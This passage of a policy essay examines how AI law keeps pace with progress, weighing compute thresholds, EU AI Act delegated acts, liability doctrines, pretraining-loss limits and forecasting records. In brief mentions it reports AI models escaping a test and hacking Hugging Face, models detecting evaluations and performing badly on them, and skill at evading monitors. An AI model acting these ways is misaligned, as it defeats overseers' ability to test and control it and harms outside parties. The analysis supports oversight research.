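Progress may now be accelerating. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data for its November 2026 report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders cannot fully check this conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The estimate also covers only one company and tasks with clear goals, so it may not apply to messier work.

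The pace of AI progress can vary independently of model scale. Suppose developers trained a model with a hundred times today's compute and then released nothing new for twenty years. Legislators would have plenty of time to study it and pass a law. Now suppose compute stayed fixed, but researchers found better methods so quickly that models gained important new abilities every month. A rule based on last year's abilities would soon be useless, even though models had not grown larger.

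Scale and AI help with research are connected in practice, since the models that now help with research took a great deal of compute to train. But the cause METR suggests could speed up progress through better methods even if training runs grew no faster.

If AI progress accelerates modestly, existing law needs only adjustment. For example, if regulators review a list of dangerous abilities once a year and progress becomes twice as fast, a review every six months leaves the same amount of progress between reviews. But reviews cannot keep getting more frequent indefinitely, because collecting evidence and consulting the public take a minimum amount of time. If important changes came faster than that, legislators would have to let another body act without them, or write rules that do not depend on current abilities. Either change could amount to replacing the existing law because of the speed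 of progress.

### Do adaptive laws work?

The AI Act contains several tools for avoiding another five-year wait. One is the delegated act, which lets the Commission change specified parts of a law without the full legislative process. Parliament and the Council normally have three months to object. The Commission can change the compute threshold this way. It can also add high-risk uses, but only within the areas the Act already lists. A chatbot sold as a companion for lonely people fits none of those areas, so adding it would probably take new legislation.

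Codes of practice fill in details that legislators left open. For example, the Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a code describes how they can show they have done so. Providers may comply in other ways. The AI Office also has a panel of 60 independent scientists, who advise on testing and can alert it to new dangers.

The Act also requires the Commission to review the banned practices and high-risk uses every year, and the broader categories and system of supervision every four years.

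The record so far is mixed. Nearly a thousand people and organisations took part in drafting the general-purpose code, which appeared in July 2025, over two months after the legal deadline but three weeks before the duties began. It turned general duties into detailed guidance within a year of the Act becoming law, much less time than the main negotiations took. More than twenty companies have signed the code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. But a signature is weak evidence that a model has become safer, and by December 2026 the Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four months.

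Technical standards did worse because the bodies writing them fell behind schedule. The Act leaves it to private European standards bodies to turn its high-risk requirements into tests that engineers can carry out, which was supposed to let the rules adapt as the technology changed. The delay was a main reason for postponing the high-risk duties.

Earlier EU laws also varied in how well they survived changes in technology. Ojanen finds that the 2002 telecommunications rules largely survived because they avoided favouring any one kind of network. Pagallo gives two less successful examples. New services such as PayPal soon made the 2000 directive on electronic money obsolete, and legislators replaced it in 2009. They also had to overhaul the 2008 aviation rules for drones in 2018.

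Pagallo worries that legislators will make the opposite mistake and revise the law too often. They amended the AI Act two years after it took effect, before its main high-risk duties had begun. A company that had spent money preparing for the August 2026 deadline gained nothing over a rival that had waited. If this keeps happening, companies may learn to put off compliance in the hope of another delay.

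Flexibility also has a political drawback. Ojanen points out that delegated acts and private standards move decisions about fundamental rights away from parliaments. A sunset clause, under which a law expires unless legislators renew it, would make legislators take responsibility again, but it would leave companies less certain about the future. Agencies also don't always use the freedom they have. Dickinson describes how US agencies have come to avoid formal rulemaking because its procedures are so burdensome, and instead rely on informal guidance that is less open to public scrutiny.

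### Law that never depended on model size

Regulators have sometimes been able to act sooner under older laws than under the AI Act. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority used the General Data Protection Regulation, which the EU had adopted in 2016, to order OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. Pagallo recounts that the service returned about a month later, after OpenAI had addressed some of the complaints, including one about the information it gave users. The Commission did not gain its AI Act powers over general-purpose models until 44 months after ChatGPT's release.

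Fraud law needs little change when a criminal uses a model to deceive someone, because the deception is the crime. Other rules need some interpretation. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received phone calls that used a copy of President Biden's voice to discourage them from voting in a primary election. Less than three weeks later, the Federal Communications Commission extended a 1991 law restricting calls with an "artificial or prerecorded voice" to AI-generated voices by issuing a ruling, without a new statute.

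Courts have held companies responsible for what their chatbots tell customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger had followed incorrect advice from the airline's chatbot about discounts for bereaved travellers. The airline argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's advice, but a Canadian tribunal disagreed and ordered it to pay the passenger about 800 Canadian dollars. The tribunal did not need to know how large the underlying model was, or even whether the chatbot used a language model.

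Defamation law is harder to apply. ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI, and a Georgia court ruled for the company in 2025. The court could decide the case under ordinary principles, since the journalist had not believed the statement, OpenAI had warned users about errors, and Walters had not shown that the company was at fault. But defamation law evolved to cover people who choose their words, and a developer does not choose each sentence its model produces. If models spread damaging falsehoods and victims could rarely prove fault, legislators might need to change the standard.

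Courts and legislators are extending product liability law to AI. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue product liability claims against Character.AI, whose chatbot her son had used before his suicide. The company argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech, but the judge declined to dismiss the case on that ground. In the EU, a revised directive will apply to products sold after 9 December 2026. It explicitly counts software, including AI, as a product, so injured people can claim compensation without proving negligence. A court may also presume that a product was defective if its technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

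Discrimination law can apply to software too. Since *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), US employers have had to justify a hiring test that disproportionately excludes one racial group, even if they did not mean to discriminate. This rule suits automated decisions because nobody has to prove intent. In 2024 a federal judge in California let a rejected applicant sue Workday, which supplies screening software, on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. The main threat to this area of law is political. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unintended discrimination.

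These cases support Dickinson, who prefers to let courts refine general principles one dispute at a time because early statutes can lock in early designs and protect established companies. But they concern fairly ordinary harms, where an identifiable victim can sue a company that can pay.

"Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety" (1984), by the economist Steven Shavell, explains why liability deters less when the damage could exceed the responsible party's assets. A company with assets of $1 billion can lose no more than that, whether it causes $1 billion of damage or $100 billion, so it has too little reason to prevent the larger accident. Someone who uses an open-weight model to help make a biological weapon would have even less to lose from a lawsuit. For harms of that size, governments need rules that apply before the damage occurs, however small the model is.

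## Do legal thresholds based on training compute still work?

A compute threshold limits a legal rule to models trained with more than a stated number of FLOP. Legislators use thresholds because developers release far more models than any agency could examine, and most are harmless. Calculating a model's training compute costs almost nothing, so officials can use it to choose which models to spend money inspecting closely.

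Some critics say the thresholds are so low that they burden small companies. Others say that dangerous models fall below them, and the same threshold can have both problems.

### Thresholds in force, revoked and proposed

| Rule | What triggers it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA | Revoked in January 2025 |
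| EU AI Act, duties for systemic risk | More than 10^25 FLOP, or a finding that the model is equally capable | In force |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations, with extra duties for developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations and annual revenue above $500 million | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic's proposed federal bill | More than 10^25 FLOP | Draft |

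President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required companies to notify the US government when they were training a model above the compute threshold. They also had to report how they protected the model's parameters from theft and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

Under the EU AI Act, training a model with more than 10^25 FLOP creates only a presumption that it poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, but may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute if its capabilities are equivalent. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, expects the threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests,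 because it is the only criterion that gives regulators a definite cutoff.

Caputo also asked whether the Act's definition of a general-purpose model covered GPT-3, or even GPT-2. The Commission gave a rough answer in its July 2025 guidelines by adding a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP. GPT-3's training compute was above that threshold, and GPT-2's was well below it.

California's SB 53 counts the compute a developer uses for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as well as for pretraining, toward its threshold. Developers must publish a report on any model above the threshold before releasing it, and the larger companies must also publish a safety framework. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the law with its counterparts in New York and Illinois, which also centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie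 Endowment for International Peace, treats the choice of which companies to cover as something California still has to get right. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions.

### How many models are above the lines?

GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 such models. It projected that by the end of 2028 there would be between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26. Outsiders cannot reliably count how many models are currently above either threshold, because the leading companies rarely publish their training compute.

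A threshold that moves with the frontier would cover a roughly constant number of models each year. Epoch AI projected that only about 15 models a year would come within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, while the number above any fixed threshold would grow faster and faster.

But a high threshold can also miss models that matter. According to *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread (backslashN, 2026), McCandlish's figure of less than 10^26 FLOP for most of this year's Claude models includes reinforcement learning. If so, most of these models are not "frontier models" under California's definition, even though the state's legislators had companies like Anthropic in mind.

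backslashN draws a gloomier conclusion about international agreements, many of which would rely on inspectors watching the world's large data centres. At the chip speeds Meta reported for Llama 3.1 405B, 10^26 FLOP takes about 7,900 years on a single H100. Colossus 2, with the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, could do that much arithmetic in about two days. An inspector would therefore have to check what a data centre was computing, since knowing that it existed would say very little.

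### The case for counting compute

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, made the fullest case for these rules. They called training compute the best available way to find general-purpose models that deserve scrutiny, mainly for practical reasons:

- A developer can estimate it before training begins, from the planned number of parameters and tokens.
- A cloud company can confirm the total from its own records without seeing the model.
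- Compute costs money, so a high line leaves small developers alone.
- A developer who cuts compute to stay below the line will usually end up with a weaker model, which is also likely to be less dangerous.

They accept that compute is a crude proxy for what a model can do, and an even cruder one for the harm it might cause, so they want the threshold to serve only as a first filter. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold would have to notify the government and evaluate the model, and the results would determine which safeguards the model needs. They think most AI rules should not depend on training compute.

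US law has used a similar filter since the 1970s, requiring banks to report cash transactions above $10,000 to the government. Nearly all these transactions are innocent, and the reports only give investigators places they might look. Congress left the figure unchanged for half a century while inflation cut its value by more than four-fifths, so the rule came to cover many transactions that its designers would have ignored. A fixed compute threshold similarly tends to cover more models over time, because computing gets cheaper every year.

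Measures that track danger more closely, such as capability tests and risk estimates, are much harder to obtain. Heim and Koessler suggest using them alongside compute, for example by adding the number of users to catch the most widely used models. But a first filter has to be easy to measure and available early, which rules out anything that requires a finished model.

### The case against

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, called the existing thresholds shortsighted and likely to fail, mainly because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. Better data, fine-tuning and longer reasoning can make a small model more capable without adding much to its training compute.

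Hooker's examples include Falcon 180B, a model from Abu Dhabi that Meta's Llama 3 8B easily outperformed with less than a twentieth of the parameters. This is weaker evidence against compute than it first appears. Llama 3 8B trained on about four times as much text, so by the 6ND rule it used around a fifth of Falcon's compute:

Falcon 180B: 6 × (1.8 × 10^11) × (3.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP

Llama 3 8B: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

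A fivefold difference in compute is still enough to put the worse model above a regulatory threshold and the better one below it. But this error is much smaller than the parameter counts suggest, which is a reason to measure compute instead of parameters.

The criticism of the specific numbers is harder to answer. None of the policies included a justification for choosing 10^25 or 10^26 rather than a larger or smaller number. Hooker notes that known harms of scale, such as memorised private data, occur in models far below either threshold. When the essay appeared, no model in use had crossed 10^26. The thresholds therefore relied on predictions about future models, and researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale.

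Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had misdescribed how the laws use compute, which is mostly to trigger notification and testing. Their argument is stronger where compute serves only as a filter. If a threshold only decides which models get tested, a mistake leads to an unnecessary test or misses a model that another rule may catch. The same mistake would be much more serious if the threshold decided who could release a model.

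Hooker would replace the fixed number with one that adjusts automatically to cover a set percentage of the models released each year, and would combine compute with other measures in a risk index. Automatic adjustment avoids long fights over the number, but a developer could not be sure before training whether its model would end up in the top few per cent. The threshold would also cover some models even in a year when every new model was safe.

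Measurement is another weak point. Hooker warns that the laws define FLOP so loosely that developers can exploit the gaps. For example, a developer can use distillation, training a small model on a stronger one's answers. The small model gains some of the stronger model's ability, but its compute count leaves out the compute used to train the stronger model. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 tried to close this gap by covering distilled models that cost more than $5 million to train.

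### When algorithms improve

A compute threshold stays where legislators put it, while better algorithms reduce the compute needed for any given ability. Suppose efficiency triples every year, which is close to the 2.8-fold estimate for 2012 to 2023. Three years after a company trains a model with 10^26 FLOP, another developer could match it with a small fraction of that:

10^26 / 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP

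| Years later | FLOP needed to match the model | Above California's line? | Above the EU's line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | No | Yes, barely |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | No | No |

If efficiency grew only 1.9-fold a year, as Patel and Han's small-scale experiments suggest, the matching models would stay above the EU's threshold for about three and a half years.

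Some capable models already fall below the EU's compute threshold. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5, but its estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute is too little to trigger the EU's presumption of systemic risk. The Commission could still designate the model as posing systemic risk based on its abilities, but someone would have to test it first.

Heim and Koessler list several reasons why lowering the threshold each year might be the wrong remedy. Regulators may learn that models of a certain size are fairly harmless. Society may become better at withstanding attacks. And as training gets cheaper, a fixed or falling threshold covers more small organisations that can't easily afford to comply.

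Whether a threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. If legislators want to keep catching a particular ability, such as helping a novice make a known poison, the threshold has to fall threefold a year in this example. If they want to keep watching the few companies that will reach new abilities first, it has to rise about fivefold a year, along with frontier training compute. After three years, a threshold that started at 10^26 would be 3.7 × 10^24 in the first case and 1.25 × 10^28 in the second, about 3,400 times higher, so one threshold cannot serve both purposes for long.

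### Reinforcement learning and inference

In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended leaving fine-tuning out of the compute counted toward legal thresholds. Developers then typically used about 1% as much compute for fine-tuning as for pretraining, and at most about 14% in the large models they knew of. Heim and Koessler argued that this was too little to matter, that scaling laws did not cover fine-tuning, and that developers fine-tune a model so many times that regulators would constantly have to recount. The explanatory text of the EU AI Act, however, counts both fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training text.

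Reinforcement learning has since made the EU's choice look wiser. A company might now use 6 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining and the same amount for reinforcement learning. The total of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP would exceed California's threshold, but pretraining alone would not.

Even so, counting compute correctly solves only a small part of the problem. Including the reinforcement learning doubles the total in this example, a small change when regulators argue about factors of ten. Reinforcement learning can have a much larger effect on ability. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pretraining can help a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20, and those estimates predate models like o3.

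Inference creates a more awkward problem, because it happens after the developer has finished training. Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) uses this rule of thumb, in which an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

If a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold, uses 10,000 times the normal amount of inference on a question, the rule gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. The model would therefore perform about as well as one trained with 6 × 10^26 FLOP. The factor of 0.7 is uncertain. Ord cites estimates from 0.5 to 1, so the equivalent training compute could be anywhere from 10^26 to 10^28 FLOP.

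Extra inference helps most with long, methodical tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. Ord notes that many techniques reach a plateau, after which more inference doesn't help. Extra inference is also expensive, since an answer that normally costs a cent would cost $100. Few people would pay that for everyday questions, but a criminal might pay it to find one flaw in a bank's software.

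Legislators could count inference compute towards the threshold. Ord objects that this would change what the law regulates, from dangerous objects to dangerous uses of objects. The same model would be below the threshold for one customer and above it for another who paid for longer reasoning, and the developer would not know in advance which rules applied. Ord instead suggests a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models that developers have trained to make good use of extra inference. The rule would still regulate the model rather than its use, but it would need a more complicated definition.

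Ord and Caputo were writing in early 2025, when reports suggested that larger pretraining runs were no longer improving models much. Caputo warned that laws based on pretraining could lose their effect just as new methods raised the risk, and that more companies might reach the frontier than regulators could monitor. Pretraining has since recovered. Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's pretraining loss has been falling much faster since early 2026. But better algorithms may explain part of that fall, and they also weaken a compute threshold because they let developers reach the same capability with less compute.

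*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined the EU's threshold, the revoked American one and the UK's voluntary code, and found that none imposes any duties concerning inference. It also assessed 20 ways of governing inference, such as having cloud companies verify their customers' identities and record what they buy. Companies already use the technology behind 15 of these methods for commercial purposes.

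Even so, they are not ready for regulators to use. None would be adequate against a government that ran models itself and wanted to hide what it was doing, and people who fine-tune a model can remove its built-in safeguards. Record-keeping also intrudes more on privacy at this stage because it covers individual users' requests. Ansari concludes that training thresholds remain useful for choosing which models to examine, but cannot govern what happens to a model afterwards.

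### The dispute over 10^25

In October 2026, a federal AI safety bill written by Anthropic began to circulate in Congress. It treated models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, responded on X by asking, "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" He wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as drafted "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reproduced part of the post.

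Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, appealed for federal legislation because of dangers such as biological attacks and a loss of human control over AI. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, Sacks said that the proposed cutoff is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP used to train leading models. Rich laboratories could afford compliance more easily than small developers, so the rule might protect Anthropic and its largest rivals from competition.

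Sacks is right that the threshold will cover smaller developers over time. At the speeds Meta reported, a training run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 6.9 million hours of H100 time. If renting an H100 costs $2 an hour, the run costs about $14 million, which many start-ups could raise. A run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $140 million.

But 10^27 doesn't describe the whole frontier well. If McCandlish's figures are accurate, most of this year's Claude models used less than a tenth of that. A bill with a threshold of 10^26, which might seem like a natural compromise, would not apply to them. Anthropic's lower threshold would cover more of its own models, regardless of how it affects competitors.

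The burden a low threshold puts on a start-up depends on the duties that come with it. Filling in a notification form takes a few days, while an outside audit for every new model could ruin a company of twenty people. Congress could answer much of Sacks's objection by copying California and reserving the expensive duties for companies with large revenues. A start-up that spent $14 million on training and had few customers would then be exempt from those duties.

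### Revenue, research spending and tested ability

Each possible substitute for training compute has its own blind spot:

| Measure | Known before training? | Reflects better algorithms? | Reflects reinforcement learning? | A way to escape it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | No | Partly, if the law counts that compute | Distil a stronger model |
| Company revenue | Yes | No | No | Train a model before selling anything |
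| AI research spending | Yes | No | No | Divide the work between companies |
| Tested ability | No | Yes | Yes | Perform badly on the tests |
| Pretraining loss | Roughly, from forecasts | Yes | No | Make the loss look worse |

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, argues for regulating companies rather than individual models. The rules would apply to any developer that spends more than a very large sum on AI research and development. Many of the risks that worry Ball and Ramakrishnan come from how a company behaves, such as how well it protects its model parameters from theft and what it lets unreleased models do internally. A rule based on one model's compute handles these risks badly, because a company might have five models just below the threshold, and a spy who got into its network could steal all of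 them. Governments already supervise banks and insurers as companies, without approving each loan or policy.

Research spending is a better test than revenue for this purpose. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, raised $2 billion in 2025 before it had a product to sell, so a revenue test would have missed it. But a spending test might include a carmaker that invests billions in self-driving software, unless the law also specified what kind of AI a company had to be building.

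Neither test covers a small company that builds a dangerous model cheaply. This gap matters more for existing abilities that are spreading than for new ones, because the biggest spenders usually reach new abilities first.

Testing a model's abilities directly comes closest to measuring what regulators want to know, because the results reflect everything that made the model capable, whether compute, data, reinforcement learning or longer reasoning. But nobody can test a model before it exists, and the results can mislead if the model detects the test and behaves differently. A government that wanted to test only dangerous models would also first have to choose which of the many released models to examine. It could use compute or spending to make that first selection with little effort.

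The EU AI Act combines several of these measures. When the Commission decides whether to designate a model, it can consider the model's test results, its training data and how many people use it. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the European market once it has at least 10,000 registered business users there. These criteria are less definite than a compute threshold and take more work to apply, so they are better suited to a later review than to initial screening.

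### Limits on pretraining loss

The thresholds in current laws determine which developers must report and test, but a developer that meets those duties may keep scaling. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has proposed that developers commit to "common limits", based partly on perplexity, that they would not cross until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

Loss has a clear advantage over compute as the basis for a legal threshold. If a developer finds an algorithm that reaches the same loss with a tenth of the compute, it can train a much better model without exceeding a compute limit, but a loss limit would still constrain it. Tenobrus of METR, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, doubted that perplexity, which is calculated from loss, was exactly the right measure but thought it much better than compute alone. Tenobrus argued that efficiency gains account for a large part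 of the recent acceleration in AI research.

Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's disclosure and also wants shared measures to prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight. But Kaplan objects to basing a limit on loss, mainly because loss does not account for reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, points out that a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

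Kaplan also argues that a developer could make its loss look worse at almost no cost. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, make the same point by observing that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. Suppose a developer removed every token containing that letter from the training text, and that such tokens made up 1% of the test text. A model with a loss of 0.70 on everything else might give each of them a probability of one in a billion, for a loss of 20.7. Its average would be:

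(0.99 × 0.70) + (0.01 × 20.7) ≈ 0.90

A model that surpassed everything in OpenAI's published figures for 2025 would have results like GPT-4o's. An auditor who inspected the results token by token would spot this trick, but might miss a subtler one. Compute is harder to game this way, because a developer who actually uses less of it normally gets a weaker model.

Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce a model that acts against its developer's intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. The concern is serious for any rule that counts only pretraining, including the version of the compute threshold that Heim and Koessler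 recommended. Anthropic would itself be bound by the limit and competes with the company that proposed it. But Kaplan's objections are technical enough for others to check, and Pachocki had already said that not counting later training was a difficulty.

Pachocki also warns that companies measure loss on different text, that nobody knows how low it can go, and that regulators can't tell from a given loss which dangers to prepare for. Larsen and colleagues considered a simple limit on loss, under which developers would train no model with a lower loss for at least a few months. They judged that it would do some good, though less than other ways of slowing AI development, and that it could be part of a larger set of rules. Besides loss, Kaplan would measure the finished model's overall ability, its skill at evading monitors, and how much it speeds up AI research.

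### What a failed threshold shows

A government can change what a legal threshold measures without changing what the law requires of those it covers. The US chip export rules of October 2022 defined restricted chips partly by how fast they could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia soon began selling China a version of a restricted chip with slower connections and the same processing power. A year after issuing the rules, the government replaced the connection speed criterion with one based on processing power, but exporters still needed a licence.

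A badly chosen threshold can do serious damage even when the type of rule is sound. American banks used to face stricter supervision automatically once they had $50 billion in assets. Congress raised that threshold to $250 billion in 2018, and Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion when it collapsed in 2023. People responded by calling for tighter supervision of banks that size, so they still thought supervision could work.

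Most repairs to compute thresholds would adjust or extend existing rules. The Commission can move the EU's threshold from 10^25 to another number without new legislation. Counting the compute used in reinforcement learning, or adding companies that spend heavily on research, would extend the rule. Even if tested ability replaced compute as the measure, developers would still have the basic duties of assessing their models and reporting on them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) called thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and advised legislators to provide ways of changing both the number and the measure.

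California's experience suggests that the compute threshold may not be the main weakness of such laws. In summer 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state's AI safety law, SB 53, did not cover the incident. A likely reason is that the law defines a reportable incident largely by death, injury or a risk of catastrophe. A lower compute threshold would not fix that. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, then asked the state to strengthen it, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

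Training compute was a reasonable measure in 2023, because developers used similar methods and got most of a model's ability from pretraining. It still indicates fairly well which companies can afford to reach new abilities first, and a rising threshold combined with research spending should work tolerably well for identifying them. But it is now a poor guide to what a particular model can do. A law that defined danger as 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP would rely on the wrong measure, and changing the number would not help.

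No threshold will cover someone who downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it for an attack, because that person uses little compute, earns no revenue and reports no test results.

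## What evidence would settle the question?

Researchers and regulators could settle much of the dispute about scale with data they can already collect or soon will. The most useful evidence would be experiments on models that differ only in size, forecasts written before new models arrive, a count of the ways lawmakers have fixed AI laws, and reports of real incidents.

### Models that differ only in size

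Some suitable families of models already exist. One is Pythia, which the research group EleutherAI released in 2023. Its eight models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and were all trained on the same text in the same order. But by the 6ND rule, the largest took about 2 × 10^22 FLOP to train, less than a four-thousandth of California's threshold. Models trained with so little compute fail at nearly every task that would worry a regulator.

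A better experiment would measure how well the regulator's tools work as well as what the models can do. If scale alone changes the kind of problem, at some size a tool should fail in a way that more staff or a stricter limit cannot fix. For example, safety tests might no longer predict how a model behaves in ordinary use. If scale only enlarges old problems, the tools should become less effective gradually, and a new training method at a fixed size should often matter more than a larger model.

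The number of sizes matters too. Suppose researchers train five models, each with ten times the compute of the last, and give each one 200 multiple-choice questions about a dangerous task. A model that guesses scores 25%, and the best possible model scores 95%. In one possible world, the score rises along a smooth curve, where x is the base-10 logarithm of training compute:

score = 25% + 70% / (1 + e^(−8(x − 23.5)))

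In another, it leaps from 25% to 95% at 4 × 10^23 FLOP.

| Training FLOP | Score on the smooth curve | Score with a jump |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 25% | 25% |
| 10^22 | 25% | 25% |
| 10^23 | 26% | 25% |
| 10^24 | 94% | 95% |
| 10^25 | 95% | 95% |

With 200 questions, chance typically moves a score of 25% by about three points, so nobody could tell the smooth curve from the jump. Testing three more models, at 1.8, 3.2 and 5.6 × 10^23 FLOP, would distinguish them. The models would score 33%, 60% and 87% on the smooth curve, but 25%, 25% and 95% with the jump. Even then, a steeper smooth curve could fit the second set of scores, and no finite number of models would rule that out.

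An easier question for regulators is how far the score can rise before they can react. If compute grows fivefold a year, a developer's score on the smooth curve would rise from 33% to 87% in under nine months, which is too fast for most legislation even without a sudden jump.

A government could afford to run this experiment on fairly capable models. A training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million, so nine models from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, each about 3.2 times the last, would cost about $20 million. Training each one three times, to see how much the results vary by chance, would bring the total to about $60 million, not including staff and testing.

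Developers could also supply some of the data. Signatories to the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) run quick tests at chosen points while they develop a model, and they may define those points by training compute. The results would show how abilities grow during a single training run, though a half-trained large model is not quite the same as a finished small one.

The experiment could still mislead. A training recipe that works well for small models may work badly for large ones, and the largest models may recognise the tests. A family of models trained without reinforcement learning would also miss any effects that appear only when size and reinforcement learning are combined, so researchers should train every size both with and without it.

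### Forecasts written in advance

Before the next tenfold increase in training compute, regulators could ask forecasters which dangerous abilities it will bring and how likely each one is. People who think scale changes governance problems qualitatively would expect even well-informed forecasters to miss important abilities. Their opponents would expect the forecasts to be good enough for regulators to update their rules in time.

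To isolate the effect of scale, organisers could tell one group of forecasters only how much compute a developer plans to use, and tell another group about the developer's training methods as well. If the second group forecast much more accurately, compute would not be the main thing forecasters needed to know.

Forecasters have made similar predictions for years, with mixed results. In a contest that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt organised in 2021, they expected the best model to score about 13% on MATH, a set of competition maths problems, by mid-2022, but it scored 50%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that the forecasts in Steinhardt's 2023 contest were too low again.

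The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers a larger tournament from 2022. Its 169 participants were either experts in fields such as AI and biosecurity or "superforecasters", most of whom earned that title by finishing in the top 2% of an earlier government-funded tournament, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% probability to this happening by then, and the experts had given it 8.6%.

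A common scoring rule squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event that happened as 1. The superforecasters' penalty on this question is (1 − 0.023)², or 0.95, and the experts' is 0.84. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. The participants greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air by 2024, so they were not pessimistic about every technology.

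Forecasts for 2025 were better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored 421 people, most of them fairly junior and many expecting rapid progress:

| What they forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard mathematics problems solved | 40% | 40.7% |
| Software faults repaired | 88% | 80.9% |
| Simple computer tasks completed | 60% | 72.6% |
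| Cybersecurity competition tasks completed | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The same forecasters gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. So two of their worst forecasts were about hacking and weapons, where a regulator most needs good ones. Some had expected companies to avoid publishing alarming results, so they were partly forecasting what companies would disclose. A question about persuasion had no answer because OpenAI dropped that category from its framework.

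In biology, forecasters have erred in both directions. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters. They expected several risky abilities to arrive around 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. But OpenAI's o3 could already match a group of leading virologists on a written test of laboratory troubleshooting, earlier than the forecasters expected. By contrast, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, found that most respondents overestimated how much language models would help novices with real laboratory work in a randomised trial.

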